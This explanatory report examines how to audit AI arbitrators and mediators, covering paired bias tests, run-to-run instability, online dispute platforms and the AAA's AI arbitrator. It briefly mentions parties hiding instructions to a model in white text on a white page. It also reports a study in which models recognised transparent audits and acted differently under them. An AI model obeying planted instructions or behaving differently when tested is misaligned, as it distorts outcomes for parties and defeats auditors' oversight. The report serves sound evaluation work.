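# Evaluating AI Systems Used as Arbitrators and Mediators in Real Disputes

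## What arbitrators and mediators must do, and how fairness can be tested

Arbitration and mediation are two ways of ending a legal dispute without a court judgment, and AI systems now take part in both. A small dispute shows how they differ. A builder refits a kitchen and sends a final invoice for €12,000. The owner pays nothing, saying that the worktop is cracked and the job ran five weeks late. The builder replies that she changed the plans twice and that the worktop was not cracked when he left.

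If the builder sues, a judge will decide. The owner does not have to consent, because the court's power comes from the state. She can usually appeal if she loses, and the public can usually read the judgment. Lawyers call this adjudication, meaning that a third person hears both sides and then imposes a result.

An arbitrator adjudicates too, but only if the builder and the owner have agreed to it, most often through a clause in the building contract. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, set out the usual procedure in its Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which many countries have enacted. The arbitrator applies the law the parties chose, gives written reasons unless they have agreed to do without, and issues an award, say €9,000 to the builder. The award binds both sides, and courts enforce it. A court can set it aside only on a few grounds, such as an invalid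 arbitration agreement, a party's inability to present its case, a decision on a question nobody submitted, or a conflict with public policy. A mistake about the law on late completion is not one of them. The loser can therefore challenge an unfair hearing but may have to accept a wrong decision, which is one reason arbitration lawyers care so much about procedure.

A mediator has no power to decide the dispute. UNCITRAL's *Notes on Mediation* (2021) describes a process in which a neutral third person helps the parties communicate, and they develop their own solution or walk away. The mediator might speak to each side in private and learn that the builder needs cash this month and that the owner mostly wants a sound worktop. The two sides could then agree on a new worktop by Friday and €10,500 on delivery. A judge deciding a claim for money would be unlikely to order those terms.

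### Three jobs for a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can summarise a contract or write a reasoned decision. It could play any of three roles in the kitchen dispute. As an assistant, it sorts the emails and photographs for a human arbitrator, who decides the claim and writes the award. As a drafter, it writes a proposed award, which a human arbitrator checks, corrects and takes responsibility for. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator in this form. In the third role, the model works alone, either deciding the claim or mediating by joining the conversation between builder and owner and suggesting terms.

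These roles overlap. If the human reviewer signs every draft without reading it, the drafter is effectively the decision-maker. An evaluation of a drafting system therefore has to test the reviewer as well as the model, by measuring how often the reviewer changes drafts and whether the reviewer catches deliberately planted errors.

### What the parties are owed

Impartiality means that legally irrelevant facts about a party do not change the result. For example, the owner's surname should not affect what she owes. For human arbitrators, the law relies heavily on disclosure. Under the Model Law, an arbitrator must disclose any circumstances likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and a party can then challenge the appointment. Disclosure is less useful for a language model because it has no shares in the building firm or relatives on its board, although the company that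 runs it may have commercial ties worth disclosing. Any partiality in the model itself comes from patterns in its training, which must be identified before anyone can disclose them.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is reached. It requires that each party can present its case, answer the other's, and have its own case considered by the person entitled to decide. England's *Arbitration Act 1996* obliges the tribunal to give each party "a reasonable opportunity of putting his case" and of dealing with the opponent's. The Model Law requires equal treatment and a full opportunity for each party to present its case. The commentary on Trans-Lex, a collection of transnational commercial law, describes these rights as the Magna Carta of any arbitration.

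The principle behind them is the right to be heard, or *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) follow the administrative lawyer Peter Cane's account of what this right includes. In a fair hearing, each party can present their case, question witnesses and have a representative. The decision rests only on material the parties could see and answer, and the reasons given for it deal with their arguments. Modern lawyers mostly treat the right as something owed to the party. Suttle and Lillis point out that the classical version was also meant to improve decisions, because a decision-maker who has heard both sides is more likely to get the answer right.

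Two items on Cane's list are hard to apply to AI. A model brings to every dispute a huge amount of training text that neither party has seen. And when a human arbitrator asks a model for its view of the kitchen contract, the reply closely resembles outside advice. The English Act entitles the parties to comment on advice from any expert or legal adviser the tribunal appoints, and the Model Law requires the tribunal to give the parties any expert report it may rely on. Legislators wrote both rules with people in mind, and whether they cover a chatbot's answer is a matter of interpretation. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) goes further than either statute, treating the prompt as discoverable evidence and the choice of model as a choice of method that a party should be able to contest.

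The third requirement is resistance to manipulation. A party manipulates a decision-maker when it influences the result by means that have no bearing on the facts or the law. With a language model, these means include doctored evidence and tricks that would not work on a human, such as instructions to the model in white text on a white page. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* raises a subtler concern, that a party who knows how these systems work may gain an advantage over one who does not. Manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate advocacy, because the purpose of a hearing is to let the parties influence the decision-maker. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the merits.

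### Why accuracy does not settle it

Giving an AI arbitrator old cases and counting how often it reaches the right result is a sensible test for easy cases, but the count soon becomes meaningless for the disputes that people actually fight over. A system that fails on the easy cases should not decide any disputes.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three leading models which party should win. GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9% of its answers, Claude 3.5 in 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 in 46.4%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even a much higher score would be hard to interpret, because judges with the full record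 had split on the same questions. The models agreed with one another far more often (70% to 79% of the time) than with the courts, perhaps because they had similar training or because the summaries made one side look stronger.

Arbitration data is also scarce. Most awards are confidential, so an outsider cannot collect and compare many of them. Court challenges do not fill the gap, because a court applying the Model Law does not review whether the arbitrator got the law right. Mediation has no correct outcome to test against. The new worktop and the €10,500 are a good settlement if the builder and the owner, properly informed and under no pressure, both prefer them to continuing the dispute. Another builder and owner with the same invoice might reasonably settle for something else.

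### The paired test

An auditor who does not know the right answer can still check whether the system's answer changes when it should not. In a paired test, the system decides the same dispute twice with one irrelevant feature changed, and the auditor compares the results. Choosing the feature takes some legal care, because its relevance can depend on the type of case. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested models on Chinese criminal cases and excluded certain crimes when testing certain features. A defendant's occupation, for example, can be legally relevant to a charge of taking bribes.

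Suppose an auditor has 200 disputes. In the original version party A has a foreign-sounding name and party B a local one. The auditor exchanges the names and leaves everything else alone, including the order of the arguments, since a model may favour whichever side it reads first or last. These are invented results:

| | A wins with names exchanged | B wins with names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins with original names** | 91 | 9 |
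| **B wins with original names** | 21 | 79 |

When the name changes from foreign-sounding to local, the decision changes in 30 of the 200 paired disputes, 21 towards party A and 9 towards party B. This share, called the flip rate, is 15%. It counts changes in either direction, so it does not show whom the system favours. The auditor measures that by comparing party A's wins, which rise from 100 under the foreign-sounding name to 112 under the local one, a net shift of 6 percentage points.

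Chance might explain this result. If the names made no difference, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses split 21 to 9, or more unevenly, in either direction about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). This calculation is the two-sided sign test, called the exact McNemar test when the data are pairs of yes-or-no decisions. A system shows directional bias when the changes favour one kind of party more often than chance would explain.

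This evidence is modest. An approximate 95% interval for the net shift runs from just under 1 percentage point to just over 11. If the auditor had also tested one other feature, such as the parties' nationality, the simplest correction for multiple tests would double the p-value to about 0.09. Audits often test far more than two features. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied a paired design to medical cases. Their larger study made 1,386 comparisons, and none remained statistically significant after correction across the whole set. In their smaller study, the data on opioid prescriptions could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report that they detected no difference without claiming to have proved there is none. They also recommend using several names for each group, because any single name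 may have associations of its own.

### Rerunning the same disputes unchanged

The 15% may be a badly wrong estimate of the share of disputes in which the names decided the matter, because a language model can change its answer even when nothing in the input has changed. This variation, called repeat-run noise, has two main sources. The first is that a model normally picks each word partly at random, to a degree that operators control with a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero removes this deliberate randomness, but the second source remains, because small differences in the order of arithmetic on shared servers can still change a close decision.

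Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model each of their 500 questions 20 times, with identical wording and the temperature set to zero. The winner changed between runs on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument.

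These percentages count a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed, so they are higher than the rate at which two runs would disagree. On a question that split 19 to 1, two runs picked at random would disagree only 10% of the time. The models are also old. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested newer models by having them apply written rules to support conversations in three identical requests. Agreement between the runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Applying a written rule consistently is probably easier than consistently resolving a question that split an appeal court, so the noise in hard legal disputes may not have shrunk to the same degree.

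The clearest account of how noise and bias combine comes from medicine. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical AI system sixteen invented patients, ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for warnings about controlled drugs, where the system had no criteria to work from. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. Auditors of AI arbitrators should expect the same unevenness. A finding on whether an invoice fell due on 1 March is likely to be steadier than one on whether a five-week delay was "reasonable".

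Their arithmetic carries over directly. Let *p* be the probability that party A wins under the original names, and *q* the probability under the exchanged names. Two runs of the original version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the exchanged version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which works out as

average of the two rerun rates + (*q* − *p*)²

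With no bias, the expected flip rate equals the noise, which is the average rate at which reruns of the same version disagree. A real bias adds only the square of the change in a party's chances. Suppose exchanging the names in an evenly balanced dispute raises A's chances from 50% to 60%, which most people would call a serious bias. Reruns would disagree 50% of the time for the original version and 48% for the swapped one. The expected flip rate is 50%, which is one percentage point above the average of those two rates and no higher than the rate for the original version alone. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues want both versions rerun and insist that a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence of fairness.

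Suppose the auditor reruns both versions of each of the 200 disputes unchanged and no decision changes. Then the names caused all 30 flips, and they decide roughly one dispute in seven. If instead the reruns change 14% or 15% of decisions, most of the 30 flips would probably have happened anyway, and nobody could identify a particular dispute that the name decided. The 21-to-9 split means the same in both situations, because pure noise is equally likely to flip a decision toward either party. The sign test is therefore valid without any reruns. The auditor needs the reruns to learn whether the system is steady but swayed by names in certain disputes, or erratic everywhere with a slight lean. These call for different remedies, and the erratic system has a problem even if the lean turns out to be chance, since a party's money depends on which run it happened to get.

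The noise is hard to eliminate. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority of five runs removed only 39% of it in their main model. At temperature zero, three of the four models they ran on their own hardware became perfectly consistent, but the answers of a model on a commercial server still differed in about 2% of comparisons. They also warn against auditing a system at temperature zero if it will run at another setting, since that amounts to testing a different decision-maker. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measured how rewording a request affected 25 AI judges, similarly recommends reporting a judge's stability relative to its agreement with itself, under the conditions in which it will be used.

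### Faults that a paired test misses

A paired test detects only bias related to what differs between the two versions. If a model tends to side with builders against householders, swapping the parties' names will not reveal it, because their roles stay the same. The auditor would have to vary the roles as well, but in many disputes the roles are legally relevant. Opposite biases can also cancel out. A model that favours local names in building disputes and foreign names in shipping disputes could pass the sign test with an even split.

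Paired tests can also miss poor procedure. NZDRC's *Arbitrator Breached Duty to Act Fairly* describes a dispute between two English football clubs, Fleetwood and Fylde, in which the arbitrator sought a third party's opinion, did his own internet research, and relied on both in finding Fleetwood liable. This breached his duty to act fairly. He might well have done the same if the clubs' names had been swapped, and a paired test would then have found no fault. A language model with a search tool could repeat his mistake in every case it handles. Finding this kind of fault requires reading the record to see what the system consulted, whether the parties saw it, and whether its reasons answer their arguments.

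The test also can't detect that a system is applying the wrong law if it applies that law to everyone. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) put 30 questions about contracts to several systems, with twelve responses to each question. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on 25 of them, and on four of those 25 the answer was wrong. An AI arbitrator that consistently misread the rule on late completion would have no noise and a flip rate of zero.

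Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) studied audits of hiring, lending and medical triage. The models nearly always recognised a transparent audit, and they declared a tie when two candidates differed in only one detail, whether that was race or a hobby. The choice between asking for a rating and asking for a ranking mattered about as much as the demographic differences the audit was meant to detect. An arbitration audit has a small advantage because the two sides of a real dispute never have identical files, and a name is one detail among hundreds. The auditor loses that advantage by using short, tidy summaries that look like test questions.

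Exchanging the parties' names to test for bias is hardest in mediation. An arbitrator working from documents produces one decision from one file, but a mediator's second message depends on how the parties answered the first. Even with the same names, two mediations of the kitchen dispute would diverge within a few exchanges, so differences unrelated to the names build up as the conversation goes on. An auditor can still exchange the names and compare the opening proposals, or run many simulated conversations and compare the average settlement. But an auditor cannot learn from simulated parties whether a real owner would have felt pushed into the deal.

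## Online dispute platforms and a damage claim with altered photographs

Software had handled disputes between real people for about two decades before anyone used a language model to judge one. Much of the technique comes from eBay. A buyer whose parcel never arrives picks the problem from a short list and answers follow-up questions. The software then passes the complaint to the seller and offers the usual remedies, such as a refund or a replacement. If both sides accept one, no employee looks at the case. Otherwise, eBay's staff can decide it.

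Lawyers call this online dispute resolution (ODR). Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel explain that eBay's Resolution Center could run with so little staff largely because eBay designed it around the typical disputes between its buyers and sellers. Colin Rule directed ODR for eBay and its payment company PayPal from 2003 to 2011, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*. He then co-founded Modria, which offered similar software to other organisations. Tyler Technologies, a software company that works with courts, bought Modria in 2017. One early use outside shopping was property tax appeals.

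The ABA Journal's *Tax boards use an online system to resolve disputes* gives the usual figures for eBay of some 60 million disputes a year, with 90% resolved by the software alone. These figures predate language models, and they still leave about six million disputes a year for people. They also measure workload rather than the quality of outcomes, since a dispute can count as resolved whether the buyer got a refund or gave up, and whether or not the right side won.

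eBay had a more interesting measure, which was whether users came back. The company compared what buyers did on the site before and after their first dispute. The result its former staff have described is that even buyers who lost tended to buy more afterwards, and that the buyers who drifted away were mostly those whose cases had dragged on. This is decent evidence that speed matters to people. It is weaker evidence of fairness, because someone who files a dispute may be a newly keen shopper whose purchases were rising anyway. It also covers only buyers. A system that leaned towards buyers would score well on it, and the sellers who paid for the lean would not show up.

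### A tribunal that publishes its numbers

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body that can impose decisions, and it is much more open about its results. It handles about 8,800 disputes a year, including small claims up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, condominium disputes (which the province calls strata property disputes) and a few other categories. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* describes a process that starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that asks simple questions and returns legal information and template letters. Someone who then files a claim can negotiate with the other side on a private platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree. If they still disagree, an independent tribunal member, always a human, decides the dispute, and a court can enforce the decision like its own order.

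People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times that year, and only a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves. Some surely did, but others may have learned that they had no case or given up. Only a follow-up survey of people who never filed could tell these groups apart.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's published monthly statistics are more informative. In the latest set, apparently for July 2026, disputes in the tribunal's two largest categories closed as follows.

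| How the dispute ended | Small claims | Strata property |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 232 (42%) | 67 (48%) |
| Settled by agreement | 22 (4%) | 8 (6%) |
| Final decision | 104 (19%) | 45 (32%) |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 190 (35%) | 19 (14%) |
| **Total closed** | **548** | **139** |

An agreement rate of 4% is low for a tribunal whose stated focus is helping people agree. The true rate is probably higher, since people who settle privately may withdraw the claim without reporting the settlement. However, the tribunal usually refunds fees when parties settle during negotiation or facilitation, which gives them a reason to report it.

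The default decisions are more worrying for procedural fairness. The tribunal makes them when one side never responds or stops following its directions. Nearly two thirds of the 294 small claims that ended in a decision of some kind ended this way. Perhaps most of these people owed the money and knew it, but some may have missed the notice or failed to understand it, and an auditor can't determine how many from the statistics. Even a perfectly impartial AI arbitrator would not help a party who never submitted any arguments.

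Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reach the absent parties either. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) drew 36 responses for July and 28 for August. Both summaries report that satisfaction "remains strong in most areas". The tribunal closed 848 disputes across all categories in the month that appears to be July, so if each had two parties and all of them got the survey, about 2% answered. Even if those 36 people were a random sample, a satisfaction score of 75% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%. The summaries also don't separate winners from losers, the most useful comparison for judging fairness.

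Respondents do complain about delay, and the tribunal's figures support the complaint. The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 208 days to 277 in 2024/2025, which the tribunal attributes to rising volume and too few staff. At the end of July it had 6,735 small claims open, which would take about a year to resolve at that month's pace.

Court review is the only outside check on the tribunal's decisions. A party can ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set a decision aside, for instance because the process was unfair, and the tribunal's annual report includes summaries of these judicial reviews. The summaries show the kinds of mistake judges find, but they are almost useless for estimating how often mistakes happen, because few people will pay for a court case when a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth.

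### Secret bids and how to game them

Another kind of software does not consider the parties' arguments. In 2019 a mediator, Graham Ross, introduced Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian negotiation tool, to two people with a case in England's online money claims system. A trainer was claiming about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. According to Ross, as reported in the Law Gazette, the case had been in the court process for three months and a telephone mediation had failed, but the parties settled within an hour of first using the tool. Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* describes it as the first such settlement in the court system.

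Smartsettle ONE uses blind bidding. In the simplest version, the trainer secretly enters a demand and the client secretly enters an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the program announces a settlement halfway between them. Otherwise it reports only that there is no deal, and neither side sees the other's number. The advantage is that a failed bid reveals almost nothing, whereas in ordinary haggling an offer of £1,200 becomes the floor for the next round, so both sides hold back.

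But a bid also helps to set the price, so both sides still have a reason to shade it. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out by how much in a 1983 paper on bargaining. Give the client a private limit, the most they would pay, and the trainer another, the least they would accept. Each knows their own limit and knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere from £0 to £2,000. Each bids once. In equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing their bidding alone, the bids are:

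client's offer = ⅔ × client's limit + £167

trainer's demand = ⅔ × trainer's limit + £500

To see where the first line comes from, suppose trainers follow the second. Their demands then spread evenly from £500 to £1,833. A client with limit *L*, thinking of offering *p*, can ask what one more pound would do. It would add 50p to the price in every case that was going to settle anyway, which means every demand between £500 and *p*. It would also win a few extra settlements with trainers who demand almost exactly *p*, each worth *L* − *p* to the client. The best offer balances the two:

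*L* − *p* = (*p* − 500) / 2

Solving for *p* gives two thirds of *L* plus £167. The same reasoning from the trainer's side, with offers ranging from £167 to £1,500, gives the second line.

If the client's limit is £1,400 and the trainer's is £1,000, any payment between those figures would suit both of them better than continuing the dispute. But the client offers £1,100 and the trainer demands £1,167, so the program reports no deal. Under these rules, the client's offer reaches the trainer's demand only when the client's limit is at least £500 above the trainer's. If every pair of limits is a point in a square, the possible deals fill a triangle covering half of it. The deals that actually happen fill a smaller triangle with sides three quarters as long, so they make up (¾)², or 9 in 16, of the possible deals.

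The lost deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the bidders still capture about 84% of the total possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed, also in 1983, that on these assumptions no other set of rules would capture more on average when people can keep their limits secret, provided that taking part is voluntary and nobody outside subsidises the settlement.

Unequal skill is a bigger problem for fairness. The trainer might follow the instructions and enter a true limit of £800. The client is a company that uses the tool every week and has learned that most claimants do this. Its limit is £1,400, so two honest bids would have settled at £1,100. The company's best offer against honest claimants is two thirds of its limit, £933, and the dispute settles at £867. The company has saved £233 through practice, with no change in the facts or the law. An evaluator should measure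 this advantage because the program looks neutral and treats both bids alike, even though some people would call it ordinary bargaining. The mechanism also doesn't take into account whether the client owed the fees. A claimant who badly needs cash has a low limit and will tend to get less.

These numbers don't apply directly to Smartsettle ONE, because its users can move their flags along a slider any number of times while algorithms learn their tactics and nudge them towards agreement. Repeated bidding might well have settled the failed case above, where the gap was only £67. But it also lets a patient bidder move in small steps and wait for the other side to move. One quick settlement can't show which effect is larger. An evaluator would have to run the tool with simulated bidders whose limits are known, then count how many possible deals it completes and measure who gets the gain. The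 evaluator couldn't get that count from real disputes, because the parties never reveal their limits.

### The cracked coffee table

Unlike blind bidding, deciding a damage claim requires a platform to weigh evidence. An Airbnb case that became public in August 2025 shows how badly that can go. According to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos*, a woman from London booked a Manhattan apartment for two and a half months and left after seven weeks because she felt the area was unsafe. The host, whom Airbnb had designated a "superhost", then claimed $16,000 for damage. He said she had stained a mattress with urine and damaged a sofa, a television and several appliances, and he submitted photographs, including some of a cracked coffee table.

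Airbnb reviewed the photographs and told the guest to pay more than $7,000. She appealed, offered sworn testimony from someone who had been with her at checkout, and pointed out that pictures of the same table did not match. Days after the Guardian asked Airbnb about the case, the company accepted her appeal and credited her with $580. When she said that she would not use the site again, it refunded the whole booking. It also warned the host that it would remove him if it received another similar report.

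Nothing on the public record indicates that software made any part of the decision. Airbnb's statement refers to a "specialist team" that reviews all available evidence. AI comes into the case through the host's alleged method, and the evidence that the host used it is thin. VICE's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake $16K in Damage* describes the pictures as only "potentially" AI-generated. The mismatched tables suggest that someone altered an image, but they don't show which tool was used.

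Several ordinary checks would probably have stopped the claim. The guest did the easiest one herself when she compared the photographs of the table side by side. Airbnb could also have telephoned the witness and asked the host for a live video of the table from several angles or for the original image files, which normally record when and on what device a photograph was taken. Repair quotes and dated photographs from before the stay would have helped with the other items.

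The procedure looked respectable on paper because the guest saw the evidence, answered it and had an appeal. But a fair hearing also requires someone with the power to decide to consider the answer, and that seems not to have happened. The timing suggests, but can't prove, that the newspaper's questions mattered.

Most guests don't have a newspaper to take up their case. *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages*, from the British consumer group Which?, found that 40% of members who said they had been falsely accused of damaging a rental paid anyway. That figure relies on the guests' own accounts of who was at fault, and it covers several rental companies. The group also points to Airbnb's terms, which let the company charge a guest's card up to $500 for damage after giving the guest a chance to respond. A guest who still disagrees then has to start a further dispute to get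 the money back.

### Fake damage photographs since then

Airbnb seems to have tightened its evidence standards in April 2026, according to Hostfully's *Airbnb Damage Policy* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software to hosts. *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image* (Walker, 2026) describes a later claim by an Australian host for A$1,700, supported by a picture of an overflowing toilet in a room several inches deep in water. The guest posted the picture on Reddit, where other users found that it carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output. They also asked why so much water had stayed in one upstairs room. The next day the guest reported that the claim had been refused. The story relies on an anonymous post, and Walker does not say whether Airbnb had checked for the watermark itself.

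The fullest evidence about automated decisions comes from Chinese online shopping, where platforms often refund buyers without asking for the goods back. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud, some working for merchants and some for the platforms. One platform worker said that refund-only requests of up to 20 yuan (roughly €2.50) are generally approved automatically, and another described refunds issued based on two pictures. A third said that the chatbot may classify an AI-generated image as showing a real quality problem. Buyers had sent in images of mould on durians, cracks in the edges of shoes and a phone case snapped in half. One merchant found the same doctored photograph in claims against four shops.

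Merchants use much the same checks that would have helped the London guest. They ask for more angles or a video, inspect the file's data, search for earlier copies of the picture and offer an exchange instead of cash, which dishonest buyers tend to refuse. Each of these checks can fail. Buyers often decline to make a video, and merchants can't force them to. One merchant's tool looked mainly for watermarks and found nothing once somebody had removed them. Twelve of the 17 people with merchant experience said that proving a fake cost them far more than making the claim cost the buyer. One fruit seller earned about one yuan per order, so contesting a refund wasn't worthwhile even when the seller was sure of the fraud.

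The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Zhang and colleagues chose people who had encountered it and did not interview the buyers. But a platform worker did identify a weakness in the process, explaining that staff approve a claim by default if they cannot find a problem with it. Chinese platforms mostly apply that default in favour of buyers, whereas in the Manhattan case the first decision favoured the host. In both, the party who submitted the photograph benefited because it was easy to fake and hard to disprove.

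Insurers have the same trouble. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that they admit their defences have not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork. Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at Woodgate & Clark, worries about the opposite mistake, that people are dismissing real recordings as fakes (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*).

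Simple arithmetic supports her concern. Suppose, using invented but fairly generous figures, that 100 of 2,000 damage claims rely on a fake photograph, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine pictures. It flags 90 fakes and 95 genuine photographs, so more than half of the people it accuses have done nothing wrong. If the platform rejects every flagged claim, it protects the targets of 90 fraudulent claims but harms 95 honest claimants. A flag justifies asking for the original file or a video, but it isn't enough to decide the case.

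An auditor can test for both mistakes by reversing the paired test. The system gets the same damage claim twice, once with a genuine photograph of an undamaged table and once with an altered version that shows a crack. A system that can be fooled will award money only on the altered version. The auditor also needs a second set of claims in which the crack is real, to count how often the system accuses an honest claimant of lying. Testing the human reviewers on the same files would be just as useful. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues put people's average accuracy at spotting AI-made images at about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

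## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The AAA is a not-for-profit body, founded in 1926, that administers arbitrations in the United States and, through a division called the ICDR, internationally. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called the system the first that a major arbitral institution would use to decide the outcome of cases. Mistakes matter more here than in Airbnb's decision about the coffee table, which the company could reverse within days, because an arbitral award is much harder to undo.

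At launch, the AAA limited its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It now also offers the service for two-party, documents-only commercial disputes, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. The AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 add that the AI arbitrator handles only claims for money and that binding awards are not available in California, but give no reason for the California restriction. In January the state's Senate had approved a bill barring arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

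### From claim to award

Suppose the disputed kitchen belongs to a café in Ohio and the unpaid invoice is for $12,000. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the builder files a short claim and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The café owner has ten business days to respond and agree to the procedure. If she refuses and the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration. If she agrees, the builder submits his photographs, emails and legal arguments, she submits hers, and he replies. If she has filed a counterclaim for the cracked worktop, which carries a further $2,500 fee, she can then answer his response to it.

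The AAA added that last reply in February 2026. Before then, under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the builder had the final word on both his claim and hers. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this unfairness, because it came from the timetable.

The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and each side can correct the summary of its own material. It then writes up the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues, and both sides can comment. The parties then see nothing more until the final award. The AI analyses each issue, such as whether the changed plans excuse the five-week delay, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing.

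The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects to that person for a reason such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the software picks another. The rules contain no procedure for objecting to the AI. They limit the AI and the arbitrator to what the parties submitted, which would rule out private internet research like that in the Fleetwood football case.

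The AAA's own descriptions differ on how much the AI decides. Its product page calls the AI mainly an analytical and summarising tool and says that only the human decides. Under the rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". In the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, technology chief Diana Didia also says the system goes further than summarising tools because it carries out legal analysis and proposes an outcome. An evaluator should work from the rules and Didia's account, because an arbitrator who starts with a complete draft has a different task from one who starts with evidence such as the builder's emails.

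### What the system learned from

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), which draws on an interview with the AAA manager in charge, gives the fullest account of the training. The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The developers refined it with expert-labelled examples and with feedback from construction lawyers and arbitrators. For each example, an expert might have marked each claim, the evidence for it and the contract clause that settles it.

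"Trained" can mean several things here. Developers can fine-tune a model, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles the awards. They can write the arbitrators' methods into its instructions without changing the model. Or they can have it look up relevant documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Akin Gump mentions fine-tuning, while Didia describes carefully engineered prompts and retrieval from defined collections of documents. McKinsey describes building arbitrators' expertise into the system step by step. The system may well combine all of these methods.

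An auditor needs to know whether the system retrieves past awards or was fine-tuned on them. With retrieval, an auditor who suspects that old awards slant the results can remove them from the collection the system searches and run the same dispute again. With fine-tuning, the auditor would need a second copy of the model that had not been trained on the awards. Retrieval would also violate a strict reading of the AAA's rule about considering only the parties' submissions. If the system looked up past awards while analysing the café's case, it would be relying on material that neither party submitted and that neither could normally read, since most awards are confidential.

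### What the savings figures rest on

On its page, the AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. Its leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) gave almost the same figures but attributed them to "early testing", while the page attributes them to "early results". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had issued no awards as of March 2026. The leaflet's figures therefore can't come from decided cases, and their similarity to the page's figures suggests that those don't either. The AAA also advertises the savings for commercial cases, although the explanation on the page ties them to construction disputes.

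The advertised time savings don't match the AAA's other projections. The AAA told Akin Gump that a small documents-only case, which usually takes 60 to 75 days, should take 30 to 45 with the AI. That is a saving of 50% at the low end of the ranges and 40% at the high end, about twice the advertised figure.

The deadlines in the rules allow a case to take longer than either figure suggests. If there is no counterclaim and both sides use all their time, the owner's response, the three rounds of submissions and the award take up to 45 business days, or nine weeks. Comments on the summaries add more time. An award within 45 calendar days therefore depends on the parties filing early, unless the AAA starts counting later than the day of the claim.

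The cost figure is harder to check because the page doesn't list which costs are included. If the figure covers only the $2,500 fee, a saving of 35–45% implies that a comparable ordinary case costs about $3,850 to $4,550. If it also covers lawyers' bills, the saving depends heavily on how much work the lawyers still do.

Even figures from real cases could overstate how much time the AI saves. Both sides must opt in, and a party who gains from delay has little reason to. The AI will therefore tend to get cases whose parties already want a quick decision, and these would probably have finished sooner than others even with a human arbitrator. The AAA could make a fair comparison by randomly assigning cases whose parties would accept either procedure.

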